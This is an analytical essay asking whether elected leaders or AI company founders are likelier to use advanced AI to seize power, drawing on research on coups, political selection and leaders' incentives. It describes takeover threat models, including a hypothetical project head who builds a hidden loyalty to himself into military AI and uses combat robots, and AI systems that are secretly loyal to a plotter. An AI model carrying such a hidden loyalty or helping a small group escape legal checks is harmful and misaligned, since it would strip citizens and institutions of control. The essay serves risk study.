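# Elected Leaders or AI Company Founders: Who Is Likelier to Seize Power with Advanced AI

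## What is being compared

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let a handful of people take control of a state without the soldiers, officials and supporters that this has always required. Researchers who study this danger usually focus on elected leaders, who already command a government, and the people who run the companies that build the most capable AI systems. People disagree about which of the two is likelier to seize power, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

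### The two groups, and who falls between them

Here, an incumbent is a sitting elected head of government, or a senior official who acts for one. A company leader is a founder, chief executive or other senior insider with real control over a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable general AI models of its time.

This comparison draws heavily on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research institute Forethought. They name leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI, but make no claim about how many of them would want to. They think the most plausible plotter starts out seeking much less power than a coup would bring, and may act from ideology or fear of a catastrophe otherwise, as well as from personal ambition. Their list is wider than this comparison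 because it includes unelected rulers and treats generals as potential plotters. Here, generals matter mainly as people whom an incumbent or a company leader must win over or replace.

Some people don't fit neatly into either group. A government could combine frontier AI development into one national project and appoint someone to run it. Davidson and colleagues imagine such a person, Dr. Nathan Reeves, who replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a hidden loyalty to him into the country's military systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with combat robots. He holds a public post, but nobody elected him, and his power comes from the machines he builds. An AI company owner who wins an election or becomes a minister is a different kind of hybrid, with the tools of both groups.

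These cases are easier to compare when sorted by the means of seizing power rather than by the person's title. A plot takes the executive route if it starts from the powers of elected office, and the company route if it starts from control of an AI company. Although Reeves draws a government salary, he takes something very close to the company route. The owner in office could take either route or combine them, so counting him in only one group will understate the danger from the other.

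### What counts as seizing power

A seizure of power means gaining control of a state, or control beyond the reach of its law, without legitimate authority. A general who occupies the capital with his troops and declares himself ruler has seized power in the first sense. The second sense matters more for companies, because a chief executive could escape the control of courts and regulators without taking over the government.

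A self-coup, also called an autogolpe or an executive coup, is a seizure of power by someone who already holds executive office. For example, a president might send troops to close the legislature and then rule by decree. Executive aggrandizement is slower, and Brookings' *Democratic erosion* describes it as a leader expanding his power past the checks of legislatures and courts, or interfering with the independence of the civil service. Tom Davidson, first author of the Forethought report, gave Hungary as the best recent example in Filan's podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw clear signs of the same path in the United States under the second Trump presidency.

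It can be hard to say when aggrandizement has become a seizure of power, because many of the steps along the way are legal when a leader takes them. Davidson's main case of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades from the middle of the twentieth century. By 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, but nobody can identify the day it changed.

Anyone who cites coup statistics for or against elected leaders also needs to check which definition of "coup" was used. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups and autocoups, adopts the definition most scholars use, in which elites inside the existing power structure act against the sitting executive. A count based on this definition excludes power grabs by sitting leaders, even those who shut down their parliaments. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register of coups since 1945,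 includes them in a separate category for "auto-coups". It codes one case, whose identifier matches the date of the attack on the US Capitol, 6 January 2021, as both an auto-coup and a coup by dissidents.

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by relying on advanced AI in place of human supporters. For example, a president would be carrying one out if he ignored the courts and cleared protesters with military robots that obey only him.

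Power could also concentrate without anything that could be called a coup. Rose Hadshar, another Forethought author, described such a path to the podcast host Qureshi in December 2025. In her scenario, elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with biased AI systems run by large technology companies, and a small circle decides foreign policy and investment out of public view. This resembles executive aggrandizement led by companies, and it has no settled name. A definition limited to coups would exclude it and make company leaders look safer than they are.

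### Why AI raises the question

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Davidson told Filan that after a military coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the new rulers handed power back to a more democratic government. In mature democracies, would-be plotters seldom find enough soldiers to even begin a coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

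Plotters have never needed everyone's support, though. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* treats a military coup as a contest to shape what soldiers expect each other to do. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and to be on the winning side. Plotters who take the radio station and a few key buildings can therefore get an army to go along even if it would have preferred the old government, as long as each soldier believes the others have already switched sides. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, but those battalions still have to obey, the others have to stand aside, and the country has to keep functioning afterwards.

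Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI removes the need for human cooperation at each of these points. Autonomous drones and robots could replace soldiers. AI systems could do the work of civil servants, including those in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Strikes would lose their force once machines could do the strikers' jobs. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even the loyalists who had helped him. Hadshar told Qureshi that projects such as launching a coup, running Amazon or invading a country take large numbers of willing people, which limits how extreme they can be.

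The replacement workforce could be very large. Forethought's calculation starts from an estimate that the biggest AI company will command about 10^23 computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI by then needs no more computation than a brain does for the same work, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers at once. The result depends mostly on that assumption and the range is wide, but even the low end equals the headcount of a large army.

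The same reasoning applies to company leaders. Filan asked whether arms manufacturers, which have plenty of fighter planes, had ever staged a coup. Davidson knew of no case and suggested two reasons. Weapons need soldiers to operate them, and the military trains those soldiers to be strongly committed to the rule of law. Governments also buy from several suppliers, which would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if only one, two or three companies built the AI for every weapon, collusion would become easier or unnecessary.

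The comparison depends on a strong assumption about AI. Davidson and colleagues consider systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, including weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can also do physical work through robots. In April 2025 they wrote that these capabilities were far beyond those of existing AI. The forecasts they cited for human-level AI ranged from 2026, the earliest date in one company leader's estimate, to 2116, the latest median from a large survey of researchers.

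The assumption matters more for company founders than for elected leaders. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies without AI, while Davidson concedes that a coup by an AI company is more speculative and has little precedent. If AI stalls well short of the assumed level, a company coup becomes much less plausible, and a seizure of power by an elected leader only somewhat less.

Filan raised the objection that other people would also have powerful AI and could use it to stop the plotter. Davidson accepts that the plotter needs some advantage that others lack. The Forethought report describes three: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access by a few people to much stronger systems. Without such an advantage, rivals with comparable AI could keep one another in check, and a small group would still struggle to take over a country.

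### Four meanings of "likelier"

Someone who calls politicians, or AI founders, the likelier power seekers may be answering any of four questions.

One question is who wants power more. The answer depends on character and circumstance and requires no assumptions about AI. A person can crave power without ever getting a chance to seize a state. A seizure also need not begin with a strong desire for power, as with Forethought's example of a moderate plotter who at first wants only somewhat more influence.

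Another question is who is likelier to try. That depends as much on position as on desire, because an attempt requires both a person willing to make it and a situation in which it looks possible. A mildly ambitious president with an obedient robot army may be likelier to try than a fanatical executive whose company has fallen behind its rivals.

Whether an elected leader or a founder would succeed in seizing power depends on their means and the opposition they face. The group more likely to try may be less likely to succeed. If its attempts usually fail, it may produce fewer seizures than a group that seldom tries but succeeds when it does.

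How bad a takeover would be is separate from how likely it is, but people often call the one with the worse outcome the bigger danger. Davidson gave Filan two ways to judge the outcome. A new dictatorship in a weak country matters relatively little for the very long-run future, because that country will never control much, but it is awful for the people who live there. Davidson and colleagues add that a coup in the country at the frontier of AI development might let the plotters go on to control the rest of the world. So even if a prime minister of a small state and a company leader in the United States were equally likely to seize power, the consequences could be very different.

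### Opportunity, attempt and success

The chance that a given person seizes power over a given period breaks down into three factors:

P(seizure) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success | attempt)

The vertical bar means "given". An opportunity is a position from which an attempt would have a real chance of working. The product is exact as long as nobody attempts a seizure without an opportunity and nobody succeeds without an attempt. Davidson used similar steps when Filan pressed him on the odds. He considered whether control over AI will become concentrated in a few hands, whether one of those few will decide to do something egregious, and whether the plan would then work.

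Selection, the contest that decides who reaches the post, mainly affects P(attempt | opportunity), because it determines what sort of person holds the post when an opportunity arises. Motive affects the same probability. Resources such as troops, money and data centres raise P(opportunity) and P(success | attempt). Accountability can lower all three probabilities. A court or a board may remove a leader before any opportunity arises, the prospect of prison may deter a leader who has an opportunity, and institutions that still hold real power may defeat an attempt.

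We can't tell much from character alone about who is likelier to seize power, because the chance also depends on opportunity and the odds of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person has a 50% chance of an opportunity, a 2% chance of using it and a 50% chance of then succeeding. Another has a 10% chance of an opportunity, a 20% chance of using it and a 25% chance of then succeeding. The second person is ten times as willing to use an opportunity, but each has a 0.5% chance of seizing power.

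For ordinary coups, P(success | attempt) can be roughly estimated from historical data. The Cline Center counts 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt between 1945 and early 2026, so about 54% of the 880 attempts succeeded. That figure combines every kind of plotter. The other two factors can't be estimated from these data, which don't include people who had the chance to attempt a coup but didn't take it.

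The factors are also not independent. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many leaders are opportunists who would act only if they happened to be in a position to win. If so, a better opportunity also makes an attempt more likely, and a safeguard that removes opportunities lowers two factors at once. They think such a safeguard might prevent most coup attempts, even where a determined leader could remove it.

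### Risk per person and risk per group

Whether politicians or founders are likelier to seize power can depend on whether we compare typical members or whole groups. Suppose one incumbent has a 5% chance of seizing power over some period, and each of twenty company leaders has a 0.5% chance. The incumbent is ten times as likely to seize power as any one of the leaders. But if the twenty act independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%, nearly double the incumbent's.

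Someone deciding whom to trust with a particular AI system needs the figure per person, while the figure per group is more useful to a legislature deciding where to send its auditors.

That sum assumes independence, which is doubtful. If only one company gets far enough ahead to make an attempt feasible, most of the twenty never have an opportunity, and the risk from the group shrinks towards the risk from that company's leaders. Turnover also raises the relative risk from elected leaders. A founder can stay in charge for decades while several presidents pass through office, and each new president is another draw from the pool of people who win elections.

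## Who rises to the top in politics and in AI companies

People who win elections and people who run AI companies have all come through a series of contests, each of which favours some traits over others, so neither group is a random sample of the population. The resulting differences between these leaders and other people are called selection effects.

### The path to elected office

Economic models tend to predict that running for office attracts less able people, because abler people have better careers to give up. Nordic armies have unusually good data on this because they tested most young men at about 18, long before any of them held office.

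Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (2025), matched Finnish conscripts' test results to candidates in six municipal elections between 1996 and 2017. One scale, leadership motivation, measures how much a person likes to lead groups and influence others, which is about as close as such a test comes to measuring an appetite for power. Another, dutifulness, covers honesty and respect for social norms, for instance whether someone would return extra change in a shop.

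The table shows average scores in standard deviations. Finnish men in general average about zero on each scale, and a man who scores 1 outscores about 84% of them.

| Trait | Losing candidates | Elected councillors |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership motivation | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Dutifulness | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Achievement striving | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Activity and energy | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Sociability | 0.21 | 0.30 |
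| Self-confidence | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Deliberation | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The wish to lead matters more for who runs than for who wins, since candidates have far more of it than other men but winners have only slightly more than losers. Voters seem to care more about energy and dutifulness. By their own account at 18, the councillors were both keener to lead and more honest than the average man. Young men with political ambitions might have given flattering answers, but politicians and other men differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on the test's scale for detecting this. Liking to take charge is also much milder than wanting to rule without checks. In surveys, Finnish local candidates often say they run to do something good for their community.

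Parties then decide who gets on the ballot and, in some countries, who gets a winnable place on it. Swedish parties rank their candidates, and voters rarely change the order. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked records on more than 200,000 Swedish candidates to tax data, family registers and the army's enlistment tests. Candidates placed higher on a party's list tended to be more able, and the pattern looked stronger where elections were closer. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above. Family privilege explains only a small part of these higher scores, since elected politicians also clearly outscored their own siblings.

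Finnish parties are less selective and accept most people who come forward, though they may turn away someone with a criminal record or an incompatible ideology. Parties also value obedience. Jokela and colleagues cite research in which less able candidates are often more loyal, while abler ones may be harder to control. Preferring people it can control gives a party some protection against a would-be autocrat, but it becomes dangerous once an autocrat leads the party, because he can fill its candidate lists with people loyal to him.

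We can't learn much about fundraising from Sweden or Finland. The vast majority of Swedish municipal candidates who campaign for personal votes spend less than $600, and the median Finnish candidate in 2017 spent less than €200. A serious campaign for high office in the United States costs far more, so candidates there need rich backers or money of their own. That probably favours people who can ask for money day after day and who don't mind making promises to donors with conflicting interests.

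The Finnish finding on honesty may also not apply to national elections. About half of Finnish voters in 2017 said they knew their chosen candidate personally, and fewer than one in ten had learned about the candidate from the campaign. People who have lived near a candidate for years can usually judge whether he keeps his word. Hardly any voter knows a presidential candidate that well, so a skilled liar has a better chance in a national race than in a village. Jokela and colleagues did find that members of parliament and parliamentary candidates had considerably higher non-cognitive scores than local politicians, but they studied fewer than a thousand such people.

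Studies of people who reach the very top of politics have tiny samples. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) examined 42 US presidents for traits linked to psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes poor impulse control and a lack of guilt. It focused on fearless dominance, a mix of social and physical boldness. The assessments came from hundreds of historians and biographers in several surveys (Time, *Psychopathic Traits*, 2012). Emory University (2012), where Lilienfeld worked, reported that presidents with more fearless dominance had better ratings for leadership, persuasiveness, crisis management and relations with Congress. Theodore Roosevelt ranked highest on the trait and John F. Kennedy second.

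This isn't strong evidence that elections favour bold people. Lilienfeld and colleagues related presidents' traits to how well they did in office, which can't show whether bolder candidates are likelier to be elected. The raters also knew how each presidency had turned out, and a biographer who admires a president's handling of a crisis may well describe him as fearless. With only 42 presidents, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 would be hard to tell from chance. Still, this kind of boldness would help a leader both handle a crisis and gamble on a self-coup. Lilienfeld called such traits a double-edged sword, since they may contribute to reckless violence or to skilful leadership.

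### The path to control of an AI company

Starting a company usually means giving up a safe salary for something that will probably fail, so founders are probably more tolerant of risk, or more confident, than people who stay in their jobs. The research on founders' personalities is weaker than that on Nordic politicians, mainly because nobody tested the founders before they started their companies.

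McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of founder personalities on startup success*, used machine learning to infer 30 personality traits from the Twitter posts of founders listed in the business directory Crunchbase. This method makes a very large sample possible, but founders' posts are partly advertising, so the results may reflect the personality they present in public. The founders had also already started their companies, and success or failure may have changed how they wrote.

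*Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics associated with startup success* describes a questionnaire designed specifically for founders. Successful founders scored 0.83 to 1.77 standard deviations above corporate managers and aspiring entrepreneurs on the six characteristics it measures. Even at the bottom of that range, about 80% of successful founders would outscore the average person in the comparison group. Broad personality traits usually have much weaker links with entrepreneurial success, typically 0.2 to 0.5. But the researchers developed the questionnaire from founders' own stories and interviews with experts, so it was bound to separate successful founders from other people. Success itself may also explain some of the difference, because people whose companies have succeeded will find it easier to agree that they persist against the odds.

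A founder then needs money from venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies years before anyone can know whether the founder's forecasts were right. Someone who sincerely believes an enormous claim will usually sell it better than someone who hedges. Investors therefore probably favour founders with conviction, and also bluffers whenever they can't tell the two apart. This is a guess based on incentives, not on a measured effect.

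To survive, the company then has to keep scarce researchers, suppliers and later investors on its side, which takes coalition-building much like that in party politics. FM magazine's *The traits that separate CEOs from other leaders* (2013) reported a survey of more than 3,700 executives in which chief executives stood out for taking calculated risks, leaning towards thoughtful action and reading people efficiently. Only 134 of the executives were chief executives of large companies, and the survey came from an executive search firm, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

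Manipulative people may do badly at this stage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle et al., 2012) pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that those higher in psychopathy or in Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative way of dealing with others, did their jobs worse. Most people in such studies presumably had a boss who could notice poor work. A founder has a board, whose members see much less of the daily work.

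Finally, the founder has to stay in charge as the company grows. Each round of investment brings in new owners, who may want to replace the founder with a professional manager. Some founders protect themselves with dual-class shares, which give them more votes per share than other owners have. A founder who insists on such terms early has a better chance of still being in charge ten years later. We should expect people who care a great deal about control to be over-represented among founders who still have it. This filter is more relevant to who might seize power than any other that founders pass through. It has no close equivalent in a democracy, where even a leader obsessed with control has to win re-election to stay in office.

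### Politicians and chief executives on the same tests

The Swedish army tested future politicians and future executives in the same way, which allows a nearly direct comparison of the two groups. In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used enlistment data on 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Each man took a cognitive test and had an interview with a psychologist, who looked for initiative, persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

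The median chief executive of a large company (one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets) scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test and 92% on the interview. He was taller than 74% of them and ranked above 95% on a weighted combination of all three measures.

Politicians seem similar to chief executives in general ability. Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish mayors had the same cognitive and leadership scores as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees. Members of parliament scored between that group and the heads of larger companies. The members' average cognitive score was higher than that of about 80% of men, close to the 83% for the median large-company chief executive. So neither politicians nor chief executives have a large advantage in general ability that would make them much better at plotting.

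Adams and colleagues found that founders scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations below the hired chief executives of companies not owned by a family. But the founders in their study ran family firms, most of which were presumably small and ordinary. Founders of frontier AI companies have faced much harsher competition, and probably a different kind.

For every large-company chief executive, Adams and colleagues found more than 100 men in lower-ranking management jobs whose combined scores were at least as good as the median chief executive's. Science Norway reported the researchers' suggestion that many of the most able people don't want the pressure and uncertainty of the top job. That can't be the whole explanation, because these men had already chosen management careers. Luck and contacts must account for some of the rest, and a stronger desire for power could too. We can't separate these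 explanations using the Swedish tests, which measured neither honesty nor a desire for control. The Finnish tests came closer to measuring both, but Jokela and colleagues compared politicians with people in other skilled occupations, not with chief executives. We therefore have no direct comparison of politicians and chief executives on the traits that may matter most for a seizure of power.

### Psychopathic traits and promotion

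*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 studies of psychopathic tendencies and leadership. According to Medical News Today's summary, people with these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders, with weak correlations in both cases. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there is no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

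The effect also depends on gender. Landay and Harms wrote that women who act in stereotypically male ways are penalised for it. They concluded that, at least among men, the people who choose leaders are completely failing to screen out those with psychopathic tendencies. This is consistent with the weak correlations, because a selection process can fail to screen out such people while doing little to favour them.

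### How a weak effect builds up

Even a weak correlation between a trait and success can matter when a career involves several rounds of selection. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve across the population, and consider the 1% of people who have the most of it. In each round, the top 10% of contestants advance, and their scores have a correlation of only 0.1 with the trait. The rest of each score comes from skill and luck that are unrelated to the trait and drawn independently each round.

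The average level of the trait then rises in each round by roughly

shift = r × i

where r is the correlation and i is the average score of those who advance, in standard deviations above the average contestant. When the top 10% advance, i is about 1.75, so each round raises the average by about 0.18 standard deviations. That is hardly noticeable, but the extremes change faster than the average. The people who started as 1% of the population make up about 1.5% of those left after one round, 2.3% after two, 3.4% after three and 4.8% after four. By then only one contestant in 10,000 remains, and the extreme trait is nearly five times as common as in the population.

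This result depends on the rounds being separate tests and on the trait helping in every one. If the same mix of skill and luck decided all four rounds, the share would rise only to about 2.6%. If the trait helped in three rounds and hurt by the same amount in the fourth, the final share would be about 2%. So a single round in which people can spot and punish the trait greatly reduces the final share.

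The Finnish data allow a rough check against two real rounds of selection, candidacy and election. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group, the 1% of men with the strongest wish to lead make up about 3% of elected councillors, while the least dutiful 1% make up only about 0.3%. Real selection can therefore make one worrying trait more common and another rarer, so we can't assume that a contest that attracts ambitious people also attracts dishonest ones.

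We can infer very little about a particular leader from an average. In the four-round example, more than 95% of those who reach the top don't have the extreme trait. But the chance that at least one leader has it rises with the number of leaders. Among twenty leaders drawn independently, that chance is about 18% if the trait is as common among leaders as in the population, and about 64% if 5% of leaders have it.

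A head of government has usually won several elections and faces another in a few years, while a founder with secure voting control of the company may never face another real contest. More contests give voters and rivals more chances to notice dishonesty, but they also give charming liars more chances to win. Repeated elections therefore make politicians safer than founders only if voters reject dishonest candidates more often than they reward them.

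### The argument about malevolent leaders

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that we should worry about people with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, even though they are rare. They point out that such people often manage to gain power, and that dictators with these traits were involved in some of humanity's greatest catastrophes. Malevolent leaders can also make international conflict worse, and with advanced technology, including transformative AI, they could cause suffering on an enormous scale or endanger humanity's survival. Althaus and Baumann therefore consider ways to reduce malevolent people's expected influence on the long-term future.

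*Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes malevolent traits as the "dark tetrad" of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. 80,000 Hours rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than on its top priorities.

The historical part of the argument starts with the worst dictators and looks for dark traits among them, so it can't show how many people with the same traits held power and did nothing terrible. Many of those dictators also came to power through civil war or purges inside a ruling party, where cruelty was an advantage. Landay and colleagues found only weak correlations, which suggests that ordinary workplaces favour such people much less. The argument is more convincing about how bad a takeover would be, because a sadist with absolute power would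 be worse than a vain reformer with the same power, even if both were equally likely to get it.

Althaus and Baumann suggest developing better measures of malevolent traits, but screening leaders with them would be difficult. Suppose 5% of candidates for a post are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. About two-thirds of the people it flags would be harmless. A test for malevolence would also miss the plotters Davidson and colleagues describe who act from ideology or fear of a catastrophe, and who may not score as malevolent.

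We can't tell from this argument whether politicians or founders are more dangerous, because nobody has measured whether politics or AI companies let more malevolent people rise to the top.

### Billionaires who enter politics

Some people go through selection in both business and politics. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, in *Billionaire Politicians* (2023), studied more than 2,000 people on the Forbes list of billionaires and found that over 11% had held or sought political office. These billionaires tended to seek influential posts and usually won when they stood for election. Kalyanpur puts the share at more than 15% when informal and semi-official roles are included.

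About 1.4% of the adults in Sweden's registers ran for a municipal council or the national parliament during the 28 years covered by Dal Bó and colleagues' data. By this rough comparison, billionaires are several times as likely to go into politics as ordinary Swedes, even though a municipal council seat is much easier to get than the posts billionaires want.

The global figure combines very different rates, which ScienceBlog reported as 29% in autocracies and about 5% in democracies. In some autocracies, political office probably makes people rich, rather than wealth helping them win office. The rate for American billionaires was only 3.7%. This is the most relevant figure here because many of the leading AI companies are American, but it covers billionaires of every kind, including heirs and property developers, and very few of them run anything like a frontier AI company.

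The rate is also based on the 2017 Forbes list, and the American figure may have risen since. In Good Authority, Krcmaric and colleagues described how Donald Trump chose several billionaires for senior posts after the 2024 election and picked Elon Musk to co-lead a new Department of Government Efficiency. Musk had founded the AI company xAI in 2023, so for a time he had influence inside the US government while controlling a frontier AI company.

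Musk was appointed to that role rather than elected. Appointment lets a company leader bypass most of the filters that politicians face, and so can running for office with his own money. A self-funded candidate doesn't need donors, and if his party is weak, he may not need much support from its officials either. Voters are then the main check on him, and they have to judge him almost entirely by what they see in the media.

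## What each stands to gain or lose by seizing power

A president who expects to go to prison after leaving office has much less to lose by trying to stay in power than a president of the same character who expects a comfortable retirement.

A simple bet captures the choice. Let V be what unchecked power is worth to a leader, L what he expects from staying within the law, and F what he expects from trying and failing. If an attempt has a chance p of success, it looks worthwhile to him when pV + (1 − p)F is greater than L, which means

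p > (L − F) / (V − F)

Suppose a president values seizing power successfully (V) at 100 and trying but failing (F) at 0. If he values a lawful retirement at 80, he needs better than an 80% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. If he expects prison instead and values that at 10, he needs only better than a 10% chance. Moral scruples lower V, for many people so far that no chance of success would be high enough.

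### What happens to leaders who lose office

In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) studied 2,130 leaders who held power in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003, and recorded what happened to them within a year of leaving. He called an exit regular if it followed the country's rules, as when a leader loses an election or reaches a term limit. Irregular exits broke those rules, mostly through coups, revolts and assassinations.

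About 8% of the leaders who left office by regular means suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly. Of the irregular group, 41% were exiled, 22% were imprisoned and 18% died (the percentages are rounded). So a leader's fear of leaving should depend heavily on how he expects to leave. Even a 10% chance of an irregular exit would raise his risk of punishment from 8% to about 15%.

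These figures also give most leaders a reason not to attempt a self-coup. A president who could have retired safely becomes much more likely to eventually be removed by force if he closes the legislature. AI could weaken this deterrent, since an army of obedient machines wouldn't mutiny.

The deterrent is already weak for a leader who expects severe punishment anyway, because his enemies can't do much more to him if he fails. Goemans used this reasoning to explain why some leaders start or prolong wars. In 1978, with Uganda's economy collapsing and part of his army in revolt, Idi Amin sent troops into Tanzania in pursuit of the rebels. A leader in that position may attempt a self-coup for the same reason.

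Seizing power is a less attractive gamble for leaders who can leave office safely. Krcmaric (2018) points out in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* that exile used to give them a safe way out. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Idi Amin of Uganda settled in Saudi Arabia. International courts have made exile less dependable for rulers accused of atrocities, which is good for justice but gives those rulers another reason to stay in power.

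The prospect of a good career after office may also make leaders more willing to leave. In *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders*, Baturo studied what leaders did after leaving power between 1960 and 2010. In developing countries, leaders who left by the rules had seen an average of 49% of their predecessors go on to safe and active careers, compared with 25% for leaders who had to be forced out. Baturo suggests that incumbents look at their predecessors to judge what awaits them. But countries that treat former leaders well probably also have stronger courts and calmer politics, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the careers themselves matter.

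### Leaving office in an established democracy

Goemans's 80% figure hardly applies to countries like France or the United States, where leaders almost always leave by the rules. The 8% figure fits better, but it includes regular exits in dictatorships and is probably too high for an established democracy. Democratic Audit's *It’s distasteful* (2016) contrasts the $140 million that Bill and Hillary Clinton earned from speeches between 2007 and 2015 with the fate of rulers in sub-Saharan Africa, more than a third of whom faced exile, jail or death after losing power.

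The 8% is also too low because Goemans stopped counting after a year, and democratic courts are slow. Nicolas Sarkozy left the French presidency in 2012 but didn't go to prison until October 2025. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, reports that 43% of the world's freest countries have charged a president or prime minister with a crime since 2000. Andrew O'Donohue, who studies such cases, counts more than 75 prosecutions of former presidents and prime ministers in democracies over roughly the same period, according to Harvard's Graduate School of Arts and Sciences.

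Most of these leaders could have avoided the danger by obeying the law. As Baturo notes, independent courts protect former leaders from arbitrary prosecution but can also convict guilty ones. This gives honest presidents good reason to keep the courts independent and corrupt ones good reason to capture them before leaving office. Holding office can also protect a leader from prosecution. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, prosecutors abandoned both federal criminal cases against him because the US Justice Department doesn't prosecute sitting presidents.

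Gunitsky, Sinanoglu and Jafarov (2025) argue in *Prosecuting the Powerful* that prosecuting former leaders is normal and healthy for advanced democracies. But The Conversation's *Prosecuting Trump would inevitably be political* warns that such trials are bound to look political and can divide a country.

Immunity can make a president either less or more tempted to seize power. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. This makes leaving safer for a president who has broken the law in office, but it may also protect him if he attempts a self-coup and fails. Suppose immunity raises F from 0 to 40. A guilty president whose L rises from 10 to 60 now needs a 33% chance of success instead of 10%, so he is less tempted. An innocent president, whose L stays at 80, needs 67%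 instead of 80%, so he is more tempted. Immunity that excluded attempts to stay in power illegally would still make leaving safer for the guilty president, but wouldn't make the innocent one more tempted to seize power.

### What a company leader has to lose

A chief executive who loses his job usually keeps his shares and his freedom. If he values that life at 90 on the same scale, he needs a better than 90% chance of success before a coup looks worthwhile, and hardly any plot offers that. Filan similarly suggested to Davidson that the heads of AI companies seem to have fairly comfortable lives, which should make them wary of gambling. Fear of losing their post gives incumbents a much stronger motive than it gives chief executives, especially if the incumbents have committed crimes.

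Company leaders can fear losing control of the technology, though. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told TIME that some chief executives were beginning to feel like the scientists in the film *Oppenheimer*, who watch the military take away what they have built. Company leaders can also lose their lead over rivals quickly. An executive who thinks his company will be ahead for only six months has limited time to act, as does a president near the end of his last term.

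### Money, and power for its own sake

Money is a weak motive for either group in a rich democracy. Someone with billions can already buy almost anything for sale, and a former head of government can earn a fortune legally. Fear of losing money is a stronger motive. *Convicting Politicians for Corruption* reports a substantial increase since 2000 in corruption convictions of former heads of government, so a leader who has stolen may need to stay in office to keep the money and avoid prison. A founder owns his shares legally and doesn't need to hold office to keep them. He might still want political power to protect them from a hostile government, but lobbying is far safer than a coup.

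Some people like being in charge. Almost half of the former leaders in Baturo's data who avoided jail and exile stayed in politics, while only 8% went into business. This suggests politicians value influence more than money, although many former prime ministers stay in politics just because they are still members of parliament. We have no comparable data on founders. Many keep working long after making their fortunes, but that could be because they love power or just because they love the work.

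### "Better us than them"

A sense of mission can be a stronger motive than money because it lets people see their own power as a service to others. In a 2015 speech to the African Union, which Baturo quotes, Barack Obama criticised leaders who claim that only they can hold the nation together. AI founders similarly argue that someone is going to build extremely powerful AI, and that it should be them because their rivals would be careless or tyrannical with it.

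OpenAI started from this argument. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies the argument to countries. He told an audience in 2025 that building too fast could cost humanity control of AI, but "if we don't build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win", TIME reported.

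This fear can make a coup look attractive even to a contented billionaire. Suppose the founder who values his present life at 90 comes to think a rival has a 50% chance of becoming dictator, an outcome he values at 0. Staying within the law is now worth only 45 to him, so a 45% chance of success is enough, even though he is no greedier than before.

If a tyrant really is about to gain control of the most powerful technology in history, it matters a great deal whether someone better gets it first. But founders are badly placed to judge whether their rivals are that dangerous. They know their own good intentions but see only their competitors' behaviour, and a gloomy view of competitors justifies what they already want to do. Several founders can each sincerely believe that he is the safest person to control the technology, though at most one of them can be right.

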